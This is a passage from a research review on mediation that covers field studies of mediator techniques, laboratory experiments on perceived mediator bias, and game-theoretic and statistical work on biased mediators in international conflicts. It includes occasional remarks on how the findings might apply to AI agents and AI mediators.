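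Caucuses during mediation were associated with more settlement only in labour disputes. Hiltrop found this twice, and a third study found it for union negotiators but not for management. In construction, community, small-claims, custody and employment cases, caucuses had no detectable association with settlement. This may be because union and management negotiators bargain for other people and can't easily suggest a concession in front of the other side. AI agents also bargain for others, so labour disputes may be a closer comparison for them than divorces.

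Caucuses can also improve the parties' view of the mediator while making them more pessimistic about each other. In the Maryland custody cases, parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say the mediator had respected them and not taken sides. But they were less likely to see a range of options or to think they could work with the other parent.

These results don't count against the filtering mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model, because that mediator follows a plan announced in advance. Human mediators improvise and use caucuses for many purposes, from calming people down to pushing an offer.

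### Inside Maryland's small-claims courts

Researchers observed mediations in person for *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts study led by Lorig Charkoudian, who runs a community mediation organisation in the state. Many other studies depend on what mediators or parties remember.

The cases, which included disputes between landlords and tenants, came from courts that hear small claims in Baltimore and three counties. People who arrived for a trial could try mediation first. Some had a settlement conference with a lawyer instead, and the researchers analysed both kinds of session together. If both sides consented, one observer sorted the mediator's remarks into 16 types, such as "asks for a solution" or "gives a legal assessment", and another did the same for the parties' remarks. The observers trained until they agreed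 at least 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers observed 116 cases with 269 participants, and 57 of the cases (49 per cent) ended in agreement. The parties answered questionnaires before and after the session. The researchers tried to interview them by phone about three months later, but reached only 114 participants. After 12 months, the researchers checked court records to see whether anyone had returned for an enforcement action, which means asking the court to make the other side comply.

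The researchers used a statistical method that finds remarks that tend to occur together, and identified three strategies: eliciting the parties' solutions, reflecting their emotions and interests, and offering the mediator's own opinions and solutions. They measured caucuses separately, as a share of session time. They then estimated how each of these related to the outcome, holding constant the others and measures of the parties' hostility and willingness to mediate.

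Eliciting was the only mediator strategy with a statistically significant link to agreement. Across 99 cases, an eliciting score one step higher went with about 3.4 times the odds of agreement. A step on such a score is usually about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average mediator and one who elicits clearly more than most. If the chance of agreement were 50 per cent to begin with, a one-step increase would raise it to 77 per cent. The estimate is very imprecise, though, as the data are compatible with 1.3 to 8.6 times the odds.

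Eliciting also went with fewer returns to court. In 97 cases, the odds of an enforcement action were about 65 per cent lower for each step up on the eliciting score. The odds were almost 80 per cent higher (plausible range 14 to 180 per cent) for every additional tenth of the session spent in caucus.

The parties' own accounts are consistent with this. Parties who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had controlled the outcome and pressured them, and less likely to call the outcome fair and workable. Parties whose mediators did more eliciting were less likely to report control and pressure, and more likely to say that the two sides had understood each other. Mediators who offered their own opinions and solutions got no worse ratings on the day, but their parties were less satisfied with the outcome months later.

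The Administrative Office of the Courts found no statistically significant effect of caucuses on agreement, but this is weak evidence that there is none. The best estimate is that each additional tenth of the session spent in caucus lowered the odds of agreement by about a quarter, though the data are also consistent with the odds halving or rising slightly.

The main problem with the eliciting result is how the researchers defined the strategy. Its largest component is summarising solutions, which made up 15 per cent of the mediator's remarks on average, compared with 9 per cent for asking for them. The observers' definition of summarising includes going over what the parties have agreed and handing them the written agreement, which mediators can do only when a deal exists or is close. So a session that reaches agreement will tend to score higher on "eliciting" for that reason alone, and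 the effect of asking people for solutions could be much smaller than the estimate. The court-return result is less exposed to this problem because the researchers held constant whether the parties had agreed.

These two calculations also each use 21 explanatory variables on fewer than 100 cases, and estimates from so little data are often too large. Caucuses took up only 8 per cent of the time in an average session but 71 per cent in one, so a few unusual sessions may account for much of the caucus result. The researchers add that they recorded what mediators did but not how well they did it, so a clumsy question counted the same as a good one.

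### When the mediator hardly matters

James Wall and Suzanne Chan-Serafin, a management researcher, also report on real mediations in The Jury Expert. Observers watched 21 lawyers and eight judges mediate 62 civil cases in two American cities. The mediators had handled an average of about 600 cases each. The observers recorded what everyone said, what each side demanded and whether they settled. More than half of the cases settled, but Wall and Chan-Serafin were surprised to find no detectable effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether cases settled.

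They went back to the transcripts to find out why. In 10 cases the talks stalled at once, for example because the plaintiff refused to concede anything. In another 17 the parties headed quickly for a deal whatever the mediator did. In the remaining 35 the mediator influenced the parties but was sometimes reacting to them.

The type of case mattered far more. Parties settled 89 per cent of liability claims, such as falls on business premises, but only 10 per cent of contract cases. That is discouraging for the refund dispute, which is a contract case, although the sample of 62 can't have included very many contract cases.

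Wall and Chan-Serafin had expected mediators to push harder when talks were failing, but they found two patterns. Some plaintiffs opened with demands the mediator thought excessive, and the mediator pushed hard but still got no deal. In employment and contract cases, mediators got bogged down or impatient and told the parties simply to exchange numbers, so they pushed little and also got few deals. When the two groups are pooled, the amount of pressure can look irrelevant even if it matters in each. Wissler mentions that in the same data, settlement was more likely when mediators discussed risks and weaknesses with the plaintiff a moderate number of times than when they did so rarely or constantly, a pattern that a simple comparison of more with less would miss.

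Paul Scoptur, a trial lawyer who comments on the study in the same issue, agrees that success has little to do with the mediator. In one of his cases, the defence offered $1.5 million at mediation and later settled for $2 million. He thinks the only change was that the trial was closer. A closer trial may well have shifted the defence's reservation point.

Wall and Chan-Serafin compared mediated cases with one another, not with unmediated ones, so mediation itself might help even if mediators' techniques made no difference. Bringing the parties together on a fixed day, with someone who keeps them exchanging offers, could explain many of the settlements. Wall's later studies found differences between styles, so the earlier result may partly reflect the small sample.

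The mediators pressed plaintiffs harder than defendants. Wall and Chan-Serafin think this is because plaintiffs usually concede more, so experienced mediators expect larger concessions from them. The mediators then push for those concessions and, by pushing, get them. An AI mediator trained on past settlements might pick up the same habit. Melissa Gomez, a jury consultant who also comments in The Jury Expert, finds that a party who meets aggressive tactics may conclude that the mediator is biased and stop listening. Experimenters have studied this reaction directly.

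### Why cause is hard to show

Zubek and colleagues found that community mediations were less likely to end in settlement when the mediator pressed the parties more. Pressing may have made the parties more stubborn, but the researchers preferred the explanation that stubborn parties led mediators to press and would have been less likely to settle anyway. They had already adjusted for how difficult each case looked at the start, but the mediators may have noticed signs of stubbornness that the researchers hadn't measured.

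The same reasoning casts doubt on the evidence for eliciting. Mediators can easily keep asking for ideas when the parties offer them, but will probably try something else if they get silence or insults. If mediators elicit in promising cases and press in hopeless ones, eliciting will go with more settlement and pressing with less, even if neither has any effect. This bias can't explain results where pressing goes with more settlement, as it often does in labour disputes, so those results are somewhat more convincing.

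Wissler gives several other reasons for caution. Parties often choose a mediator for a particular style, and court staff may match mediators to cases, so mediators with different styles handle different kinds of disputes. Timing also matters, since the same opinion may help after an impasse but annoy the parties in the first ten minutes. Mediators also always do several things at once. A mediator who evaluates the case may also be more confident or better prepared, and the researcher sees only the combined effect.

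Researchers also use the same word for different things. Lim and Carnevale's measure of pressing includes calling frequent caucuses. Posthuma and colleagues counted suggesting trade-offs between issues as "friendliness". Zubek and colleagues' evidence on eliciting includes mediators who suggested new ideas themselves, which elsewhere in the review counts as giving views. For "settlement", some researchers counted only full agreements, others included partial ones, and some mixed in the parties' opinion of the deal. When two studies have conflicting findings about pressing, the researchers may have observed different behaviour or counted different results.

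A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign disputes to mediators who press and mediators who don't, and keep everything else the same. This is nearly impossible with human mediators, because nobody can follow a fixed script whatever the parties say and still mediate sensibly. Wissler points out that this is a problem even in simulations, which also lack the money, relationships and feelings at stake in real disputes. The experiment is easier with an AI mediator, because researchers can give two copies of the same model instructions that differ only in whether to press or to elicit, and then randomly assign thousands of disputes to them.

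## Laboratory experiments: how perceived bias changes what disputants accept

In the laboratory, researchers can randomly assign a mediator's behaviour if they keep the mediator's job very small. In many experiments, the mediator only recommends terms that the researchers wrote in advance. The participants, usually students, play the two sides of an invented dispute. The researchers can then tell some participants that the mediator favours the other side and keep everything else the same.

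These experiments only partly support Melissa Gomez's warning that parties stop listening to a mediator who seems biased. Participants often forgave a mediator's ties to the other side once they saw fair terms. In one pair of experiments, a third party who seemed to favour the opponent even made agreement more likely.

### Ties to one side and support for one side

Suppose the marketplace where the dataset was sold supplies the mediator for the $10,000 refund dispute, and earns more when refunds are small. The buyer can call this mediator biased before it says anything. Bias that lies in a mediator's interests or ties to one party is called general alignment. Overt support is bias in what the mediator recommends or does. Even a mediator with no stake would show overt support for the seller if it recommended a refund of $4,100 when the seller would pay up to $6,000.

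In real disputes, a mediator's ties and recommended terms usually favor the same side, because a mediator who profits from small refunds will tend to recommend them. If the buyer then walks out, an observer can't tell whether the ties or the terms were the reason. Experimenters can separate the two by having the seller's ally recommend a $5,900 refund, for example, or a neutral mediator recommend a $4,100 refund.

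In *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation*, Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker (1991) based their experiment on this distinction, which they took from the psychologist Dean Pruitt. Some participants had a mediator who gained when they did better, and others had one who gained when they did worse. The researchers separately varied the recommended terms to study how each kind of bias affected what participants thought and did.

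*Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* (Carnevale and Choi, 2000) describes a similar experiment that Carnevale and Arad ran in 1996. University students negotiated with the help of a mediator that was actually a computer program. The researchers varied which side the students expected the mediator to take and which side its recommendations favoured. Students thought the mediator fairest when its recommendations were even-handed, and its conduct mattered more to them than its supposed ties.

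The ties still had some influence. Students who got an unfavourable proposal thought the mediator was fairer if they had expected the mediator to be on their side. The researchers called this a cushioning effect. A mediator whom students expected to side with their opponent became more acceptable to them by making clearly even-handed proposals.

That last result may have occurred because an opponent's ally who recommends an even split is being fairer than the disputant expected. A mediator with known ties to one side can therefore gain some trust from the other by being visibly even-handed.

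The cushioning effect concerns how fair the mediator seemed. A buyer may well still think a friendly mediator is fair after an unfavorable recommendation of $3,000, but reject it anyway.

### Even-handed by whose standard

The students in these negotiations had been assigned their side of the dispute at most an hour or so earlier, which may be why balance appealed to them. People with a real commitment to their side seem to judge differently.

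Arad and Carnevale had shown this in a 1994 study, which Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues recount in *From the Field to the Laboratory* (2020). Arad and Carnevale wrote two proposals for settling the conflict over Jerusalem, one that favoured Israeli preferences and one that was more even-handed. Pro-Israeli students and students without a side each read one proposal, which the researchers attributed to the president of the American Jewish Congress, the president of the Arab League or "the Swiss prime minister" (Switzerland has no prime minister). Students without a side judged the source's trustworthiness by how balanced the proposal was, while pro-Israeli students judged it by how well the proposal suited Israel.

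The study included no pro-Arab students. If such students judged proposals in the same way, no proposal could have earned the full trust of both sides, because each change that pleased one side would have displeased the other.

A mediator can therefore look biased without having done anything wrong. Bland and Ross (2008) describe how this happens in *Relational Barriers*, drawing on research and on their own peacemaking work in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. People in a conflict tend to assume that they see the facts as they are and that the other side's view is distorted. They expect an objective outsider to agree with them, and take disagreement as a sign of hostile bias. If both parties think this way, each can accuse the same neutral mediator of favouring the other.

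In the refund dispute, a mediator who recommends $5,000 may seem biased to both sides if each thinks its own reading of "cleaned" is the obvious one. So complaints of bias from both sides are weak evidence that a mediator is biased.

Parties also look for qualities other than impartiality. Arnold (2000), in *Mediator Insight*, had participants bargain as representatives of student employees and varied how much they believed the mediator knew about their interests and needs. Participants found the mediator more credible when the mediator seemed better informed. Those who found the mediator credible also found the mediator more acceptable, and credibility affected how they saw the recommendations. Because participants responded to what they believed the mediator knew, a mediator can more easily earn trust it doesn't deserve, for instance by repeating back each party's concerns before recommending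 the same terms it would have recommended anyway.

### A third party expected to side with the opponent

*The Effects of Partisan 3rd Parties on Negotiator Behavior and Outcome Perceptions* (Conlon and Ross, 1993) reports a case where apparent bias helped. In two experiments, the researchers told participants before the negotiation that a third party had ties either to their own side or to their opponent's. The third party later imposed a settlement, and the researchers varied how much the settlement favoured each side.

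Participants who believed that the third party was close to their opponent expected to get less, which made agreement more likely. They were also more satisfied with the outcome and with the third party than participants who believed that the third party was close to them. Conlon and Ross consider this consistent with prospect theory, which holds that people judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. For example, a buyer who expected a $3,000 refund would see $5,000 as a gain, while a buyer who expected $7,000 would see it as a loss.

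These third parties were arbitrators, however, and an arbitrator's bias changes what a party can expect if talks fail. Suppose an impasse in the refund dispute leads to arbitration, which costs each side $500, and both sides expect a neutral arbitrator to award $5,000. The buyer should accept any refund of at least $4,500, and the seller should pay up to $5,500. If the buyer comes to believe that the arbitrator favours the seller and will award only $3,000, it should accept as little as $2,500, which widens the range of possible deals from $1,000 to $3,000.

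But that assumes the seller hasn't heard about the bias. If the seller also expects an award of $3,000, it will pay no more than $3,500. The range of possible deals is again $1,000 wide, and the bias has only moved the likely deal in the seller's favour. If each side thinks the arbitrator favours it, with the buyer expecting $7,000 and the seller $3,000, no deal is possible. So a known tie to one side leads that side to demand more and its opponent to demand less, and the effect on a real dispute depends on both changes.

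This arithmetic doesn't apply to a mediator, who doesn't decide the outcome after an impasse. The psychological effect, that people who expect little are easier to please, could carry over to mediation, but it may be weaker without the threat of an imposed result.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of an imposed settlement affects bargaining less than one might expect. *The Influence of Third-Party Power and Suggestions on Negotiation* (Conlon, Carnevale and Ross, 1994) compared third parties who could impose a settlement with third parties who could not. Participants saw the first group as more powerful, but this power had little effect on the offers participants made. If students bargain in much the same way under a mediator and a possible arbitrator, results from one may tell us something about the other. But the experiment varied the third party's power and suggestions, not which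 side the third party was friends with, so it can't show that the results of Conlon and Ross would hold in mediation.

The power to impose terms may also affect how biased the third party actually is. In the first study in *Identity-b(i)ased Intervention of Third Parties* (Loschelder, Bündgens and Trötschel, 2012), 34 students at the University of Trier acted as third parties and had to help two other students divide 72 shares. For half of the participants, one disputant supposedly also attended Trier. A computer simulated both disputants, who each finally demanded 48 shares, so the talks always failed. Each participant first proposed a split as a mediator and, after the talks failed, imposed one as an arbitrator.

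Students with a tie to one disputant proposed splits as balanced as everybody else's when they mediated, but when they arbitrated, they gave the disputant from their own university about three shares more than the other. Loschelder and colleagues had predicted this, because if a mediator favours a friend, the other side will probably reject the proposal. Three shares out of 72 is a small favour, though, and the difference between the two roles just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Arbitration also always came second, after participants had watched both sides make greedy demands, so the order may explain some of the change.

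If the explanation is right, each side's freedom to refuse limits the effect of a mediator's bias, but only when the disfavoured side can recognise a bad proposal. A buyer who doesn't know what similar claims usually settle for may think a biased mediator's proposal of $4,100 is fair and accept it.

### Offers devalued because an opponent made them

People also tend to value a concession less once an adversary has offered it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

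*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses the best-known demonstration, which dates from the Cold War. Researchers asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it at least fair to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when the researchers attributed the same plan to neutral analysts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

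A plan lost about half its support when it came from the adversary, but only a little when it came from a neutral outsider. This is encouraging for mediators, who could propose terms that one side would have been willing to offer anyway. In the refund dispute, corrected labels might look like an easy way out for the seller if the seller suggested them, but like a sensible solution if the mediator did.

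A mediator's proposal can also make it easier to concede. Carnevale and Choi report that in the first laboratory studies of mediation, in the late 1960s, negotiators could accept a mediator's suggestion without feeling weak, because the mediator took responsibility for the concession. The effect was strongest when talks were hostile and time was short.

Neutral survey respondents have nothing at stake, and a mediator's standing doesn't always persuade disputants to accept its proposals. Bland and Ross warn from their experience in the field that the weaker side in a conflict may react coolly to trades proposed by a powerful third party if it finds the process humiliating, even when the trades would improve its position.

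Part of the devaluation can be reasonable, because an opponent's willingness to give something up is a hint about what it is worth. If the seller is quick to offer corrected labels, for example, the buyer may infer that the seller plans to do the corrections badly.

But inference doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011), participants tended to disparage a concession that a professor had offered, compared with one the professor hadn't. They did this significantly less if they had first focused on a personal value important to them. Thinking about one's values provides no new information about a professor's motives, so it shouldn't have reduced the effect if the cause were purely logical inference. A second study replicated the result and ruled out distraction and a better mood as explanations. Ward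 and colleagues think the cause is mainly motivational.

Software agents may show only one of the two parts. An agent that reasons well should still consider why the seller is offering corrected labels. But it has no self-image to defend, so the motivational part could disappear, unless a language model has picked up the same habit from human writing. Researchers can directly measure whether models favour some sources over others.

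### Suggestions from a neutral third party

If bias were the main obstacle to accepting a third party's suggestions, suggestions from a neutral one should work well. Belarouci, Lenglin and Suchon tested this in *Conciliation, Social Preferences, and Pre-Trial Settlement* (2025) with 414 participants in France, nearly all students. The third party, which they call a conciliator, could not impose anything, so this was a form of mediation, but it also could not hold private meetings or filter what the parties told each other.

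Every participant first earned €15 by converting numbers into letters a hundred times. Two "litigants" then had 60 seconds to agree on how to divide a loss of €10 between them. If they failed, the computer applied a split drawn in advance, which stood in for a court's judgment, and took another €1 from each. Each litigant had a 50 per cent chance of learning the judgment before the talks began. The conciliator always knew the judgment and kept the full €15 whatever happened, so had no reason to favour either side or to want a settlement.

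The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, varying whether there was a conciliator and whether judgments could fall anywhere or were always extreme. Participants played ten rounds that counted, with changing partners, and the computer picked one of those rounds for payment.

Litigants reached agreement in about 70 per cent of all rounds. With ordinary judgments, they failed to agree 0.2 percentage points more often with a conciliator than without one, and with extreme judgments, 2 points more often. Both differences are well within what chance would produce. The data are consistent with a benefit of up to about 7 points, but not with a large one. The conciliator did not change the average split either.

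It did help litigants agree in less time and with fewer offers. That saves money for people who pay lawyers by the hour, but matters little to two agents that can exchange a hundred offers in a minute.

Belarouci and colleagues classified participants as selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality, based on 14 choices about dividing money with a stranger. When both litigants were selfish, a conciliator led to more equal agreements. This result may be especially relevant to agents, because two agents instructed to get the most for their own principals resemble a selfish pair more than any other. But the conciliator didn't make selfish pairs reach agreement more often, and an equal split isn't always the right outcome.

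The suggestions may have done so little partly because litigants could not accept one directly. One litigant had to make it as an offer for the other to accept, so the neutral suggestion came to the second litigant as an opponent's offer. This may have brought back some of the devaluation that a neutral source avoids.

The conciliators' suggestions also revealed part of the judgment. When a conciliator spoke first, its suggestion moved about 47 cents away from an equal split for every euro that the judgment did. A litigant who didn't know the judgment could therefore learn something about it from the suggestion, but this didn't necessarily help the two sides agree. When there was a conciliator and the judgment was extreme, talks failed 20 percentage points more often if both litigants knew the judgment than if neither did. Someone who knows that the court will charge the other side nearly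 the whole loss has little reason to compromise, and the other side may resent a lopsided deal enough to refuse it. So even if a mediator in the refund dispute establishes the true error rate and both sides then expect the same outcome, they may still not reach a deal.

The experiment by Brunetti and colleagues, in which a neutral mediator's recommendation didn't systematically raise agreement, is consistent with this. Participants first did a task in which nobody could tell whether a good score came from effort or luck, and the scores determined what each would get if the talks failed. Some pairs then received one mediator's recommendation, some learned what the mediator thought was fair, and some received a recommendation combining several mediators' views. None of the three systematically made outcomes fairer either. The benefit for participants who trusted the mediator was clearest with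 the combined recommendation.

A combined recommendation is easier to get from AI models than from people, since an operator can ask several models and average their answers. But averaging only removes errors that the models don't share, so a party who thinks they all have the same bias has no more reason to trust the average than a single model's answer.

### Accepting the mediator, the proposal and the outcome

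"Acceptance" covers three decisions in these experiments, and perceived bias affects each differently. A party first decides whether to work with the mediator at all. The mediator's ties to the other side matter most at this stage, because the party has little else to judge the mediator by, but fair conduct can make up for them later.

A party judges a mediator's proposed terms mainly by how good they are for itself. When the terms are poor, a friendly mediator may seem fairer than a hostile one, but none of the experiments on mediator alignment shows that a party will accept terms worse than its reservation point because a friendly mediator recommended them.

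Satisfaction with the outcome depends heavily on what the party expected beforehand. It is the only one of the three measures on which a third party expected to be hostile did better than one expected to be friendly. This would be a poor reason to choose such a mediator, because an operator could raise satisfaction scores by leading both sides to expect very little, without improving any settlement.

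Designers of AI mediators should therefore not treat a good result on one of these as evidence about the others. Participants in a trial may call the mediator fair but still reject its proposals, or they may accept a proposal because they couldn't tell that it was poor.

It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond the laboratory. The participants were mostly students, some of the samples were tiny, and the stakes were often a few euros or points in a game. Participants also didn't have to justify a loss to a board. Higher stakes could make people more suspicious of a mediator's ties, or make them examine the terms more closely and care less about who proposed them.

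The experiments also largely leave out the decision whether to accept a mediator, because the researchers assigned one and participants could not refuse. In a real dispute, a party that distrusts a mediator's ties can refuse to begin, and then the mediator can't win it over with an even-handed proposal. Governments at war have that choice, and some have accepted mediators who openly sided with their enemy.

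## Records of international conflicts: whether biased mediators succeed

In June 1999, after months of NATO bombing, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia sympathized with Serbia, but NATO had still wanted it to mediate. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, failed to persuade Argentina's generals to settle with Britain after they seized the Falkland Islands. Haig sent an envoy to warn their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight unless there was a settlement. Galtieri replied that they wouldn't, but they did.

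Both mediators gave the same kind of warning. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) attributes the different results to whose side each mediator was on. Haig admitted to sympathising with Britain, so Argentina could expect the warning from him whether or not it was true. Russia wanted a good deal for Serbia, so it had no reason to exaggerate NATO's resolve. Two cases prove little, and the scholar Andrew Stigler disputes this account of Kosovo. He argues that Russia no longer backed Milošević and that the threat of invasion wasn't important.

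Kydd's more surprising claim is that a neutral mediator who wants only peace has the same problem as Haig.

### A warning that nobody believes

Suppose side A and an opponent are dividing 100, and A can demand either 80 or 50. A soft opponent would accept either demand, but a tough one would accept only 50. If the talks fail, A is left with 30. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the opponent is soft, so demanding 80 would bring it 65 on average, while demanding 50 would bring it 50 for certain. A therefore demands 80, and the talks fail 30 per cent of the time.

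A mediator now joins with some information of its own, perhaps from intelligence services or earlier dealings with the opponent. The information is imperfect. It puts the chance of a soft opponent at either 90 per cent or 20 per cent, and for these to average 70 per cent, the higher figure must come up in five cases out of seven. If the mediator reports honestly and A believes it, the results are as follows:

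| Chance that the opponent is soft | How often | A's best demand | Talks fail | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 cases in 7 | 80 | 10% | 75 |
| 20% | 2 cases in 7 | 50 | never | 50 |

Overall, only about 7 per cent of talks fail, and A's average result rises from 65 to about 68. The opponent does no worse, because a soft opponent sometimes faces a demand of 50 instead of 80, and a tough one sometimes gets a deal instead of an impasse.

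A mediator who shares A's interests will report honestly. If the opponent is probably soft, an honest report gets A an average of 75 instead of 50. If the opponent is probably tough, an honest report gets A 50 instead of the 40 it would average by demanding 80.

A mediator who wants only a settlement will say that the opponent is tough whether or not it is, because if A believes this, it demands 50 and the talks never fail. But A can work out that it would hear the same warning either way, so it ignores the mediator and demands 80. The talks again fail 30 per cent of the time, four times as often as with the mediator who cares about A.

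The problem arises because the mediator loses nothing by giving the warning and A cannot check it. A mediator that favours the opponent has the same problem, since it too would always tell A to ask for less.

In Kydd's full model, the opponent's cost of fighting can take any value in a range and A can propose any split, but the result is similar. To be credible, the mediator must favour A by at least a certain amount, but not by too much. Suppose A's 30 after an impasse consists of 45 in winnings minus 15 in costs, and the mediator cares about A's winnings but not its costs. Even when the opponent is probably tough, such a mediator values a demand of 80 at 52 on average, more than 50. It would always urge A to demand 80, so A would ignore it too.

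Kydd's mediator has information of its own, so Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't apply to it. Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), doubts that mediators usually have such information before they talk to the parties. Haig probably learned of British resolve from the British government, which had an incentive to appear resolute. If a mediator knows only what the opponent told it, A has to worry about the opponent's honesty as well as the mediator's.

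### What a lie costs the mediator

In Kydd's model, a neutral mediator lies because it faces no penalty for lying. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds a penalty that the mediator faces if somebody exposes the lie. This penalty can make a neutral mediator honest.

Suppose the mediator in the example earns 10 for every settlement. When the opponent is probably soft, lying raises the chance of a settlement from 90 to 100 per cent, which is worth 1 on average. If a lying mediator has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, any penalty above 20 makes the average loss from lying larger than the gain.

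Crescenzi and colleagues argue that democracies face larger penalties for misleading the parties because a free press is more likely to expose them. In 1852 the US Senate demanded the instructions the government had given R. M. Walsh, an envoy mediating between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. President Millard Fillmore released them, and the *New York Times* printed them in full, which made it harder for Walsh to mislead either side.

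The researchers tested the idea on disputes over territory, rivers and maritime areas in the Western Hemisphere between 1816 and 2001. Third parties stepped in more often, and succeeded more often, when the potential mediator was a democracy and when the two sides belonged to more of the same international organisations. This fits the theory, but the researchers didn't observe whether anyone lied or was found out, and democracies may be good mediators for other reasons.

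Mediators who live among the parties also have a reputation to protect. Svensson (2013) argues in *Research on Bias in Mediation* that religious and civic leaders risk too much by bluffing, because they will have to deal with both sides long after a foreign diplomat has gone home.

### Settlements in civil wars

The best-known statistical evidence that biased mediators can succeed comes from civil wars. *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (Svensson 2007) covers all armed conflicts within states from 1989 to 2003, with states, organisations and individuals as mediators. Success meant a negotiated settlement. Mediators on the government's side made a settlement more likely, while mediators on the rebels' side had no significant effect.

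Kydd's theory doesn't predict this difference. A mediator close to the rebels should be able to persuade them that the government will fight on, just as one close to the government can persuade it that the rebels will. Svensson explains the difference by arguing that governments have more to fear from signing, because a settlement gives rebels legitimacy, time and access to official structures that they could exploit later. A mediator close to the government can reassure it that they won't.

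Salamanca offers another explanation, based on information. In the model, the rebels know how long they can keep fighting, and the government doesn't. The mediator follows a communication plan that both sides know, and a biased mediator is one whose plan serves one side's interests. When the conflict of interests is severe, a pro-rebel mediator protects the rebels by passing on nothing, and so achieves nothing. A pro-government mediator passes on as much as it can get the rebels to reveal. In most other conditions, the two biases lead to the same outcome.

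Svensson counted a mediator as biased if it had a history of supporting one side, and acknowledges that a mediation effort counted as biased if any of its mediators was. Some of the successes may therefore be partly due to neutral mediators who worked alongside biased ones.

In a later study of peace agreements since 1989, Svensson found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to get terms such as power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. Mediators who favored the rebels tended to produce deals with political power-sharing and outside guarantees, while those who favored the government tended to produce amnesties for the government side, which may make peace easier but let human-rights abusers go free.

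Other evidence fits Kydd's argument more directly. If a biased mediator works by persuading its own side to give way, that side should make larger concessions. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in international crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that the challenger did worse when it was allied with the mediator. But Kydd points out that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have bribed or threatened their allies instead of informing them.

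### Evidence for impartial mediators

Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) took a similar approach to Kydd's but reached the opposite conclusion. Both a game-theoretic model and a statistical analysis indicated that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Mediation aimed at the parties' private information also did better than other kinds of intervention, including coercion.

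Part of the disagreement is over what "biased" means. Salamanca, citing a later article by Kydd, says that Kydd calls a mediator biased if it ranks the possible deals as one party does. Rauchhaus calls a mediator biased only if its ideal outcome lies outside the range between what the two parties want. In the $10,000 dataset dispute, the buyer wants a full refund and the seller wants to pay nothing. A mediator that thinks $7,000 is right is impartial by Rauchhaus's definition. But it agrees with the buyer that the larger of any two refunds below $7,000 is better, so it could credibly tell the buyer that the seller won't go above $5,000. Mediators that mildly favor one side in this way may explain some of the success of "impartial" mediators.

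Burcu Savun's 2008 study, which usually counts as evidence for biased mediators, distinguishes absolute from relative bias and argues that relative bias matters more. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) summarises absolute bias as a mediator's closeness to one side, regardless of its ties to the other, and relative bias as how much closer it is to that side than to the other. For example, a country that trades heavily with both sides has strong ties to each but little reason to prefer either. As with Savun's findings on information, the effect of such ties is hard to separate from that of the influence they bring.

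*International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) also argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. The paper's evidence is qualitative and meant to show that the claim is plausible, so it can't settle a disagreement between statistical studies.

### Teams with a friend on each side

A single mediator can't favour both parties on the same issue, but two mediators can each favour a different party. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 had more than one mediator. Menninga calls such an effort balanced if it includes mediators biased toward each side, and finds that balance makes an agreement more likely.

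This fits Kydd's argument, because each side hears about the other's resolve from someone it can believe. Menninga puts more weight on reassurance, since each side also has a friend who can protect it if the other breaks the deal. The benefit appeared only in small teams. In Burundi, many mediators failed to coordinate and sent the parties conflicting signals. Balance also affected whether an agreement stopped the violence, but in ways Menninga had not expected, so a higher rate of signed agreements doesn't necessarily mean that violence stops more often.

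*Leanings and Dealings* finds something similar for international organisations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. The comparison is useful because both kinds could look neutral from outside, whether their members' biases offset each other or their members had none. However, organisations with more trade leverage also succeeded more often, and members who support a side can pressure it as well as inform it.

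### Who mediates which conflict

All these comparisons have the same weakness as the field studies of mediators' techniques. Mediators choose which wars to offer help in and the parties choose whether to accept them, so the assignment of mediators to wars is not random.

Suppose biased mediators settle 60 per cent of easy conflicts and 30 per cent of hard ones, while neutral mediators settle 50 and 20 per cent. If biased mediators take on 20 easy conflicts and 80 hard ones, and neutral mediators take on 80 easy and 20 hard, the biased mediators will settle 36 conflicts and the neutral ones 44. A researcher who compares these totals will conclude that neutral mediators are more effective, even though biased mediators do better with both easy and hard conflicts.

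Researchers can adjust for difficulty where they can measure it, but they disagree about whether mediation tends to go to harder or easier conflicts. Menninga writes that it goes to the conflicts the parties can't resolve by themselves, which makes mediators in general look less effective than they are. Svensson found that mediators from within the country raised the chance of a settlement but tended to take the easiest conflicts. Crescenzi and colleagues concluded from their data that parties and mediators turn to mediation when it is most likely to work.

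Beber argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are the least likely to offer to mediate. A country with a stake in a war has a strong motive to get involved, but the stake also makes it biased. If Beber is right that bias makes mediators less effective, the mediators in the historical record are worse than the countries that stayed out. The argument fails if Kydd is right about bias, so the selection problem can't be settled separately from the question of whether bias makes mediators less effective.

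A marketplace that compares AI mediators by settlement rate would have the same problem if sellers with weak cases all preferred the same mediator. The marketplace could avoid this by assigning mediators at random.

### Accepting the other side's friend

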